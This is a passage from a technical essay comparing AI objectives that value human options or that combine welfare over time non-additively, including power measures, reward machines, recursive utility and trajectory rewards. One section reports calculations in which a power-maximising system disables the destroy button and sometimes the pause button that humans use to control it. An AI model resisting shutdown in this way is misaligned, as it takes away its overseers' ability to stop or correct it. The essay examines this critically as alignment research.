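where h runs over the people and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with least power. U is always negative, and values closer to 0 are better. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people each have 1 bit. The sum in brackets is then ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them loses their only choice, that person alone contributes 1, so no gain to the other can make up for the loss. Gains to two others can. With three people at 1 bit the sum is 1.5, but if one falls to 0 bits and the others rise to 3, it is 1.25, which the measure counts as an improvement.

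The parameter η measures aversion to inequality between times. In one future, two people have 1 and 2 bits and then swap places, while in another both have 1 bit and then both have 2. If η is 1 and there is no discounting, both futures total −1.5. If η is 1.1, as in the 2025 experiment, the first totals −1.457 and the second −1.467, so the first, which is steadier over time, is slightly better.

The system discounts U at each step and adds up the results. In the 2025 version it then maximises the expected total, as a standard reinforcement learner does. The 2026 version arrives at the same U from its axioms, but adds a parameter ρ for aversion to uncertainty. If D is the discounted total of −U along a trajectory, long-term power is

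$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[D^{\,\rho}\right]$$

Suppose one policy gives a D of 1.1 for sure and another gives 0.2 or 1.8 with equal chance. Lower D is better. When ρ is 1, the gamble is better because its average D is 1.0. When ρ is 2, the sure policy is better because its D squared is 1.21, while the gamble's averages 1.64. The system can calculate long-term power one step at a time only when ρ is 1. For other values, it would have to keep track of the running total, as in the earlier case of risk aversion.

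When ρ is 1, the proposal still adds up a number for each step, but that number isn't welfare and can rank futures very differently. The table is for one hypothetical person and counts only the choices open at each step, with ξ and η set to 1 and no discounting.

| Future | Total welfare | Bits at each step | Total of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 20 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −2 |
| Closed | 20 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −3.5 |
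| Miserable, with four options throughout | 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | −1 |

The measure separates Open from Closed, as an admirer of Sen might want. It also ranks the miserable future above both.

It also can't always distinguish futures that differ in who holds power. Because it combines across people before combining across time, a future in which two people take turns having 1 and 2 bits ties with one in which each keeps the same level throughout, just as Ann's and Ben's two worlds tied. Heitzig and Potham describe the reverse order as an alternative and say they chose theirs mainly for pragmatic reasons.

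### What a power-maximising system would do

Much of the evidence consists of calculations for simple situations. In one, a system can do task A or task B for someone and has two buttons. If it labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a fully rational person has 1 bit of power. If it ignores the buttons and does A, the person has 0 bits. If it plans to obey the buttons but doesn't label them, the person has only a one-half chance of getting the task they want. The squares of that chance for the two tasks add up to 2 × ¼ = ½, or −1 bit. So the system has a reason to make promises, because giving up some of its own options gives the person more.

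It would also limit how many options it offers, because people choose less reliably from longer menus. The best number is roughly

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

where β measures how rational the system takes the person to be. With β at 2 and ζ at 2, it would offer about six options. An older measure called *empowerment*, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, depends on how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. A system that maximised it would offer as many options as it could.

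The system would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. Suppose the person errs 10 per cent of the time and γₕ is 0.99. In the 2026 calculation, their capability is 0.89 if the system obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so asking once is best. The 2025 paper recommended asking twice because its formula left out the discount on the first round.

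The buttons for pausing and destroying the system are more worrying. Heitzig and Potham find that the system would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because pressing that one would permanently deprive people of its help. It would leave the destroy button working only if it thought people were very unlikely to press it, so it would value the option because it expected nobody to use it. The system could also disable the pause button. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without, and the system keeps the pause button working only if the chance of a pause at each opportunity is below about 1 in 11.

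The 2025 paper also has a learning experiment in which a robot and a simulated human share a small grid world, and a locked door separates the human from part of it. The robot doesn't know which square the human wants to reach, and treats every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The result shows that helpful behaviour can come from an objective that mentions no particular goal. The experiment didn't test the more controversial parts of the proposal. It included only one human, so power didn't have to be shared among people. The human also wanted to reach a square behind the door, so a robot that valued options only for their use would have done the same. Heitzig and Potham say that tests in large environments with real people are still needed, and the 2026 paper leaves them to later work.

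### Whose options count, and which ones

The formula for U assumes a fixed list of people. If ξ is 1 and η is 1.1, one person with 1 bit gives a U of −0.47. Adding a second person with 1 bit lowers U to −1, even if the first loses nothing. With nobody on the list, U is 0, its highest possible value. A system that could change the size of the population would therefore have a reason to reduce it, unless the dead stayed on the list with little power. Every further step also adds a negative number, so a future that ends early scores better unless the evaluator keeps scoring after the end. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties with population ethics and with who counts as human, but they regard these as problems that welfare theories share.

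Sen's objection about dreadful options also applies here. The axioms disregard the content of goals, so being able to poison the reservoir adds as much to someone's power as being able to clean it. The measure does account for consequences. If people would probably use the poison, the system would withhold it, because many of them would later lose power. But if nobody would ever use it, the option counts in full. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could weight goals by how likely people are to have them. That would reduce the problem, but the system would then have to learn about people's goals after all.

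The count also depends on how the world model divides up the world. If it distinguishes eight shades of blue, someone who can paint a bus any of those shades has 3 bits, while someone who can choose between a train and a bus has 1. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, and propose a version in which every state is a goal. But in that version people get credit for things that will happen whatever they do. Only one path remains from step 2 of Closed, through steps 3 and 4. With γₕ at 0.9, the sum is 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 = 2.47, which makes 1.3 bits, though the people have no choice left. Open still scores higher, but people with no control no longer score 0 bits.

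An error in the model can mislead the system even if the measure is right. If the model overstates how rational people are, the system will offer them too many options. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but false world models, including wishful assumptions about how people behave. Partly for this reason, the system doesn't fully maximise its objective, but chooses better actions more often than worse ones. If two actions have expected totals of −1 and −2, it chooses the first about 97 per cent of the time under the setting used in the 2025 experiment. The system might also count power that people have only while it keeps working. To discourage such dependence, a designer can make it assume a small chance of breaking down at every step.

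### How much welfare an option is worth

Few people would accept the miserable future just because it offers more options, so a planner who values options has to weigh them against welfare. Suppose each bit at each step is worth b points of welfare. Open then totals 20 + 4b. If Closed improves a little, so that its people have welfare levels of 5, 6, 6 and 6, it totals 23 + b. Open is then better only if b is above 1, and neither the axioms for counting options nor the formulas for power give a value for b.

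An expected sum of welfare already counts what people gain by using their options, so only those who think options have value apart from their use have a reason to add a bonus for them. Others can still use power as a substitute for welfare where nobody can measure or predict welfare, but they should stop wherever they can do either.

Heitzig and Potham mention an arrangement that needs no exchange rate between welfare and power. An action would be permissible only if it left expected long-term power at least as high as it would be if today's level lasted forever, and the system would serve other aims within that limit. This rules out giving up options to gain welfare. It would also forbid a policy that permanently raised everyone's welfare from 5 to 8 if long-term power fell below the limit by a thousandth of a bit.

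## Formal representations of value that is not a sum over times

A measure of power changes what an evaluator adds up over time, but the result is still a sum. Someone who thinks the adding itself is wrong needs another way to represent the value of a future. They can combine the welfare scores by a rule other than addition, keep a running summary of the past, track events with a small automaton, define the value of a future in terms of the value of what remains of it, or assign a value to the whole trajectory at once.

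### Other rules for combining the scores

The smallest change keeps the welfare scores and replaces the sum with another function A:

$$V = A(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

A rule might score a future by its worst step or by the product of its steps. The worst step is 2 in Earned Rise, Lucky Rise and Falling, and 5 in the flat futures, Open and Closed. The product is 384 for the first three and 625 for the flat futures. Both rules rank the flat futures first, and neither distinguishes a rise from a fall because both ignore order. A rule that adds only the last two steps does distinguish them, giving 14 to the rises, 6 to Falling and 10 to the flat futures.

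The suitable function depends partly on what the scores mean. Hall and colleagues summarize what welfare economists have proved about combining different people's welfare. Under a few further conditions, an evaluator who can tell who is worse off, but not by how much, should look only at the worst-off person. One who can compare gains between people should use a weighted sum. One who can compare each person's gains only with that person's other gains should measure how far each person is above a fixed baseline and multiply those amounts. Hall and colleagues suggest that a planner who can't compare welfare between times might likewise multiply the amounts for different times.

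Multiplying removes one difficulty with sums. Doubling the scores at step 2 reversed the order of the totals for (8, 4) and (5, 6), but the products are 32 and 30 before the doubling and 64 and 60 after it. But multiplying requires the evaluator to set a baseline for every time. Measured from 0, the futures (8, 4) and (5, 7) have products of 32 and 35. Raising the baseline at step 1 to 4 changes the products to 16 and 7, which reverses the order. Multiplying is also closer to adding than it looks, because a product of positive scores ranks futures the same way as the sum of their logarithms.

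A planner who likes steadiness might apply a standard index of inequality to decades instead of people. Hall and colleagues point out that the Gini index is lower for costs of 3 and 3 than for costs of 1 and 2. A planner who minimised it over two decades would therefore choose 3 and 3, and be worse off in both.

Many of the alternatives are as easy to calculate as a sum. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) uses the fact that a program can compute a discounted sum or a discounted maximum one reward at a time. If x is the current reward and R is the result for the later steps, the new result is x + γR for the sum, max(x, γR) for the maximum, and min(x, R) for the worst step. The paper proposes changing the rule for combining rewards while keeping the states and rewards the same, and notes that even in a toy environment the sum, the mean and the maximum can favour different policies.

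Chance makes this harder. Suppose people are at 5 now, and a coin toss will put them at 2 or 8 in the next and final step. The worst step will be either 2 or 5, so its average is 3.5. But the average score at each step is 5, so the worst average is also 5. According to *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, a method from 2006 wrongly treated the two corresponding calculations for the maximum as the same.

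A planner who cares about the expected worst step also has to know the past. Suppose the alternative to the coin toss is a sure 4. If the lowest score so far is 9, the toss is better, because its expected worst step is 5. If the lowest score so far is 5, the toss's expected worst step falls to 3.5, and the sure 4 is better. The current state doesn't include the lowest score so far unless somebody adds it.

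### A running summary of the past

An evaluator can carry a record z from step to step, update it with each new score, and let the reward depend on it:

$$z_t = g(z_{t-1}, x_t) \qquad r_t = r(z_{t-1}, x_t)$$

For the worst-step rule, z is the lowest score so far. The first reward is the first score, and each later reward is the change in z. Scores of 5, 2 and 8 therefore give rewards of 5, −3 and 0, which add up to 2, the lowest score.

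To apply the 2-point bonus for ending higher than one began, an evaluator needs to remember only the first score and whether the history currently qualifies for the bonus, as the theorems about reward functions implied. An evaluator who knows which step is the last can wait until then to award the bonus, and so needs to remember only the first score.

Rewarding steadiness also requires recording little history, only the previous score. No sum of per-time scores could rank (2, 2, 8, 8) above (2, 8, 2, 8) and also (8, 8, 2, 2) above (8, 2, 8, 2). But if the reward at each step is the current score minus half the size of the change since the previous step, the first sequence in each pair totals 17 and the second totals 11.

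Other wishes require the evaluator to store far more information, and it isn't always obvious which. For example, a society that lets old grievances lapse could forget them gradually or after a fixed period. To forget gradually, the evaluator stores one running total and multiplies it by, say, 0.9 before adding each new score. Counting exactly the last ten steps requires storing ten scores, because the evaluator must drop the oldest one at each step. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are about 26 billion possible records of ten scores.

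However long the record, Earned Rise and Lucky Rise still tie if it contains only welfare scores.

### Reward machines

A reward machine records events instead. It has a finite set of nodes and is always at one of them. When an event ℓ occurs at node u, the machine moves to a new node and pays a reward:

$$u' = \delta(u, \ell) \qquad r = \sigma(u, \ell)$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes an agent that must find equipment, then gold or platinum, then a market. The reward machine gives no reward until the agent reaches the market, and none even then if the agent skipped the equipment or stepped into a trap.

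A machine for "a promise made is later kept" needs three nodes. Here a town council may promise to repair a pump.

| Current node | Event | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | The council promises a repair | Promise open | 0 |
| No promise | The council repairs the pump | No promise | 0 |
| Promise open | The council repairs the pump | Promise kept | 2 |

Any other event leaves the machine in its current state and gives no reward. The same repair therefore earns 2 points if it follows a promise and none otherwise.

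A similar machine can reward Earned Rise over Lucky Rise by moving to a new node when people dig canals and giving a bonus when a good harvest follows. But it would give the same bonus to a society that dug useless canals and was then saved by rain. The machine checks the order of events, while Earned Rise and Lucky Rise differ in what caused the rise. To capture that difference, the designer needs an event such as "a harvest watered by the canals", and somebody has to establish that it occurred.

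The basic machine also ignores how long things take. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks, so that a council could lose its bonus if it took more than ten years. In the paper's opening example, a taxi has to collect a passenger by a deadline and drive slowly throughout. In another, an agent takes the same route twice but pauses where waiting carries a small penalty the first time and a larger one the second, for returns of about 6.4 and 5.1. The events come in the same order both times, so a machine without clocks would treat the two trips alike. When time comes in whole units, the clock reading becomes part of the state. Readings beyond the largest number in the rules can share one entry, so a ten-year deadline adds 12 possible readings (0 to 10, and "later").

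Designers don't always know the machine in advance, and learning one from rewards is hard when the rewards are noisy. If a kept promise gets a reward of 1.9 one year and 2.1 another, a learner that treats both numbers as exact may find no machine that fits, or may keep adding nodes to explain the difference. Corazza and colleagues, who published a shorter version of this work in 2022, let each move give a random reward from a range and look for the smallest machine consistent with the rewards observed. The learner has to know how large the noise can be, and the noise must not make one reward indistinguishable from another. Welfare scores could easily fail this second condition. If raters agree that an ordinary year is worth about 5 but give a year with a kept promise anything from 3 to 9, the learner may not be able to tell the two kinds of year apart.

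In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) try to recover a machine without seeing any rewards, nodes or labelled events. They use the fact that if an agent acts differently in the same state after two histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. They prove that it is enough to examine histories no longer than the number of states times the square of the maximum number of nodes, which is 900 steps for 100 states and three nodes. The proof assumes that the observer knows how the agent would act after each of these histories. Even then, several machines can fit the behaviour equally well, so the observer may learn that something in the past matters without learning what people value about it.

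Machines also grow quickly when they track several things. Ten separate promises with three nodes each require 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combined nodes.

### Value defined through the rest of the future

Koopmans had a more general idea than the discounted sum. He let the value of a future depend on welfare now and on the value of what remains, combined by a function W called an aggregator:

$$V(x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots) = W\big(x_1,\; V(x_2, x_3, \dots)\big)$$

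The discounted sum is the case where W is x + γV. But the weight on the future could depend on how people fare now. Suppose it is 0.5 when current welfare is below 5 and 0.9 otherwise. Raising current welfare from 4 to 5 then adds 1 directly, plus 0.4 times the value of everything that follows. The improvement is therefore worth 1.8 if what follows is worth 2, and 9 if what follows is worth 20. A sum over times can't represent this, because the value it gives an improvement at one time doesn't depend on what happens later.

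With Koopmans's aggregator W, the value of a continuation doesn't depend on the past, and W never falls when that value rises. The past therefore can't reverse the ranking of two continuations, so no aggregator of this kind can represent the 2-point bonus, which does reverse such rankings.

The economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin added chance in 1989. Their preferences first reduce an uncertain future to a single number m, the sure value that would be equally good, and then combine m with current welfare:

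$$V = \big[(1-\gamma)\,x^{\rho} + \gamma\, m^{\rho}\big]^{1/\rho} \qquad m = \big(\mathbb{E}[V'^{\,\alpha}]\big)^{1/\alpha}$$

V′ is the value from the next step onwards. The exponent ρ controls dislike of unevenness over time, and α controls dislike of risk. A lower exponent means more dislike. In the expected discounted sum, ρ and α must be equal.

Two-step futures with γ = 0.5 show the difference. A planner with ρ = 1 and α = −1 values a sure 2 followed by a sure 8 at 5, the same as a steady 5. But this planner values 5 followed by a coin toss between 2 and 8 at only 4.1, because m is 3.2. The planner is therefore indifferent to variation over time but dislikes risk. A planner with the two exponents swapped values the future with the coin toss at 5 and the sure 2 followed by 8 at 3.2. Someone who maximises an expected sum of square roots has to dislike both risk and variation over time.

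However, this gain applies only to uncertain futures. When nothing is random, m is the value of the future from the next step onwards, and raising both sides of the formula to the power ρ turns it back into a weighted sum of transformed scores. The five example futures involve no chance, so a sum can rank them in any way that Epstein–Zin preferences can.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* lets both parts of the calculation depend on the history h:

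$$V(h, x, \text{plan}) = W\big(h,\, x,\; M(h, V')\big)$$

M now replaces m, and people who have been through a disaster may weigh risks differently from people who haven't. This covers the 2-point bonus, habits and much else, but the evaluator seems to need the entire history. The paper therefore gives three conditions under which two histories can share one entry in the record: the current physical state is the same after both, every plan for the future has the same value after both, and the two histories still match after any identical next step.

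If the evaluator counts only the value still to come and awards the 2-point bonus at the end, the histories (2, 4) and (2, 9) can share an entry. But (2, 4) and (3, 4) need separate entries, because a future that ends at 3 earns the bonus only after (2, 4).

The third condition is needed because two histories can be equivalent before a chance event and differ after it. Suppose one history adds 2 points to everything that follows if it rains, another adds 2 points if it doesn't, and rain has an even chance. Before the weather is known, any given plan is equally good after either history. Once it rains, the plan is 2 points better after the first history.

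The paper proves that the resulting record is the smallest one that retains the physical state and lets these preferences be valued step by step. The record can still be large, because some preferences depend on nearly everything. To construct it, the evaluator must already be able to compare any plan after any history with any other, which is close to having the valuation itself.

### A value for the whole trajectory

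The most permissive approach assigns a number directly to the whole trajectory τ:

$$V = F(\tau)$$

F can express any verdict about the states and actions it covers, but a planner has no general way to find a good future under F without examining an enormous number of them. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, study a class of rewards for which planners can do better. These rewards are *submodular*, which means that whatever happens adds less to the total if more has already happened. In their example, drones monitor roads, and a drone learns much less from a road it checked a moment ago than from one nobody has checked.

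Even for one drone in a world without chance, and under standard assumptions about computing, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value for every reward in this class. Zolfimoselo and colleagues therefore measure how far a particular reward is from a sum. Let Δ(x | Z) be what a visit x adds if the visits in Z also happen, and let B be any set of visits more than m steps before x. Their *pre-window curvature* is

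$$c_m = 1 - \min \frac{\Delta(x \mid B \cup Z)}{\Delta(x \mid Z)}$$

This number is the largest proportion by which events more than m steps back can reduce the value the present adds. It ranges from 0, where events that old cannot reduce that value at all, to 1, where they can reduce it to nothing.

The planner can then replace F with a sum of stage rewards, each of which depends only on the last m steps. Zolfimoselo and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest expected sum achieves at least 1 − c_m times the highest expected value of F.

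A simplified case has one drone, three steps and two roads. A first look is worth 10 on road A and 7 on road B. A repeat look after ℓ steps is worth a fraction 1 − e^(−0.4ℓ) of the first look's value, which is about a third after one step and 55 per cent after two.

| Route | True value | Sum without memory | Sum that remembers one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 16.6 | 30 | 16.6 |
| A, B, A | 22.5 | 27 | 27 |

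Without memory, the planner stays over road A and gets 74 per cent of the best value, though the theorem guarantees only 33 per cent. A planner that remembers one step finds the best route but still overestimates its value. With a memory of three steps, the guarantee rises to 80 per cent.

These figures apply to a planner that optimises the sum exactly, which is impractical for a large team. Zolfimoselo and colleagues therefore plan for one drone at a time, which lowers the guarantee for a memory of three steps to about 44 per cent, minus an allowance for estimation error. In their simulations with 20 drones, a longer memory helped most when roads took longest to become worth checking again. With 20 times the computing time, a rival method did up to 6 per cent better for teams of up to 15 drones, but worse with 30.

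Moorhouse's remarks about history left open how far back a society's past affects its present value, and the curvature measure makes that question precise. If that influence fades quickly, c_m falls quickly and a sum over fairly short periods loses little. But the bound covers only diminishing returns, and many of the reasons people give for caring about history involve increasing returns. If canals alone add 1, a harvest alone adds 4 and the two together add 7, the harvest adds 4 without the canals and 6 with them. The reward is then not submodular, and the theorem doesn't limit how much a sum might lose. The theorem also assumes that an additional visit never lowers the total, so it can't directly represent an event that spoils what came before.

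### The five futures compared

The table shows which of the example futures each approach can tell apart when the state records welfare and events but not what people could have done. A reward machine could track events other than the canals.

| Approach | Rises from Falling | Earned from Lucky | Open from Closed | What it must remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst step or product | No | No | No | The lowest score or the product so far |
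| Running summary for the 2-point bonus | Yes | No | No | The first score, and whether the bonus is held |
| Reward machine for harvests from canals | Earned Rise only | Yes | No | Whether people have dug canals |
| Koopmans's aggregator | Yes, if times have different weights | No | No | Nothing about the past |
| History-dependent recursive utility | Yes | Yes | No | Every difference in the past that affects later value |
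| Function of the whole trajectory | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly everything |

Every approach in the table assigns a number to a sequence of states and actions. If Open and Closed have the same sequence, they get the same number, however complicated the calculation, which explains the column for Open and Closed. Adding memory doesn't help, because the two don't differ in their pasts.

The difference between the two futures has to be recorded in the state. If each step also records whether people could still change course, every approach in the table can distinguish the two, as the plain sum already did when it added a point for each step where people could. The hard part is then deciding what to record. Measures of reachability and power are candidates. A very detailed state might already include the rocks that block the way out of Closed, but the evaluator would still have to work out that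 there is no other exit.

### What the added freedom costs

When a planner cares about several things, the memory requirements multiply. The 2-point bonus needs up to 22 records, the promise machine has three nodes, and its ten-year clock has 12 readings, which makes up to 792 combinations for every physical state. Remembering recent states in full takes much more memory. With 100 physical states, a planner that remembers the last three as well as the current one has to distinguish 100 million situations.

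A system can also learn what to remember. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) train an agent to update a compact summary of its history and choose actions from that summary. A chatbot, for example, can't interpret a user's "yes" without remembering the question. The agent adjusts both the summary and its choices to earn more reward, instead of first learning to predict what it will observe. In five test environments, this compared favourably with two methods based on prediction.

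The guarantee weakens quickly as trajectories get longer. Its main term grows with the length of a trajectory to the power 3.5 and shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, so doubling the length requires about 128 times as many trajectories for the same guarantee. The agent may need far fewer in practice. The guarantee is only that further small adjustments to the policy will eventually make little difference, which can also be true of a policy that is far from the best.

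The usual planning method can fail even when the planner knows everything relevant. Engineers usually find the best policy by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state separately, a procedure called Bellman recursion. Hall and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for some fairness aims. A small case with the burdens from their earlier example shows why. A coin is tossed before a single task. After the toss, either one agent does the task alone and bears a burden of 10, or two agents share it and bear 8 each. The planner wants to minimise the larger of the two agents' expected burdens.

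The best plan assigns the task to one agent after heads and to the other after tails, so each has an expected burden of 5, compared with 8 each if they share the task. But once the coin has landed on heads, the first agent faces a burden of 10, so a planner who applies the same aim from that point will prefer sharing. The original choice after heads was right only because of what the planner would have done after tails.

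Hall and colleagues show how to find such plans by choosing the actions in all states together, but a later planner could still abandon the plan. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* rules out this problem with an axiom that requires people to agree with their future selves. The axiom makes calculation easier, but someone who thinks a fair coin toss can justify an unequal result has a reason to reject it.

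Perhaps the most serious drawback of a flexible formula is that it can be made to fit almost any verdict. Welfare scores alone separate the five futures into three kinds, which can be ranked in 13 ways if ties count. A full record of events separates them into four kinds, which allow 75 rankings. Adding information about options separates all five, which allows 541. A designer who starts with a verdict can therefore find a formula that delivers it, so the fit is no evidence that the verdict is right.

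Looking for the smallest machine or the shortest record constrains the designer somewhat, because a formula with few parts can't be adjusted to fit every new case. For instance, the designer could write down the promise machine and then ask people about promises that the council kept late, kept by accident or made under threat. If the designer has to add a node after each answer, the machine is only storing people's answers.
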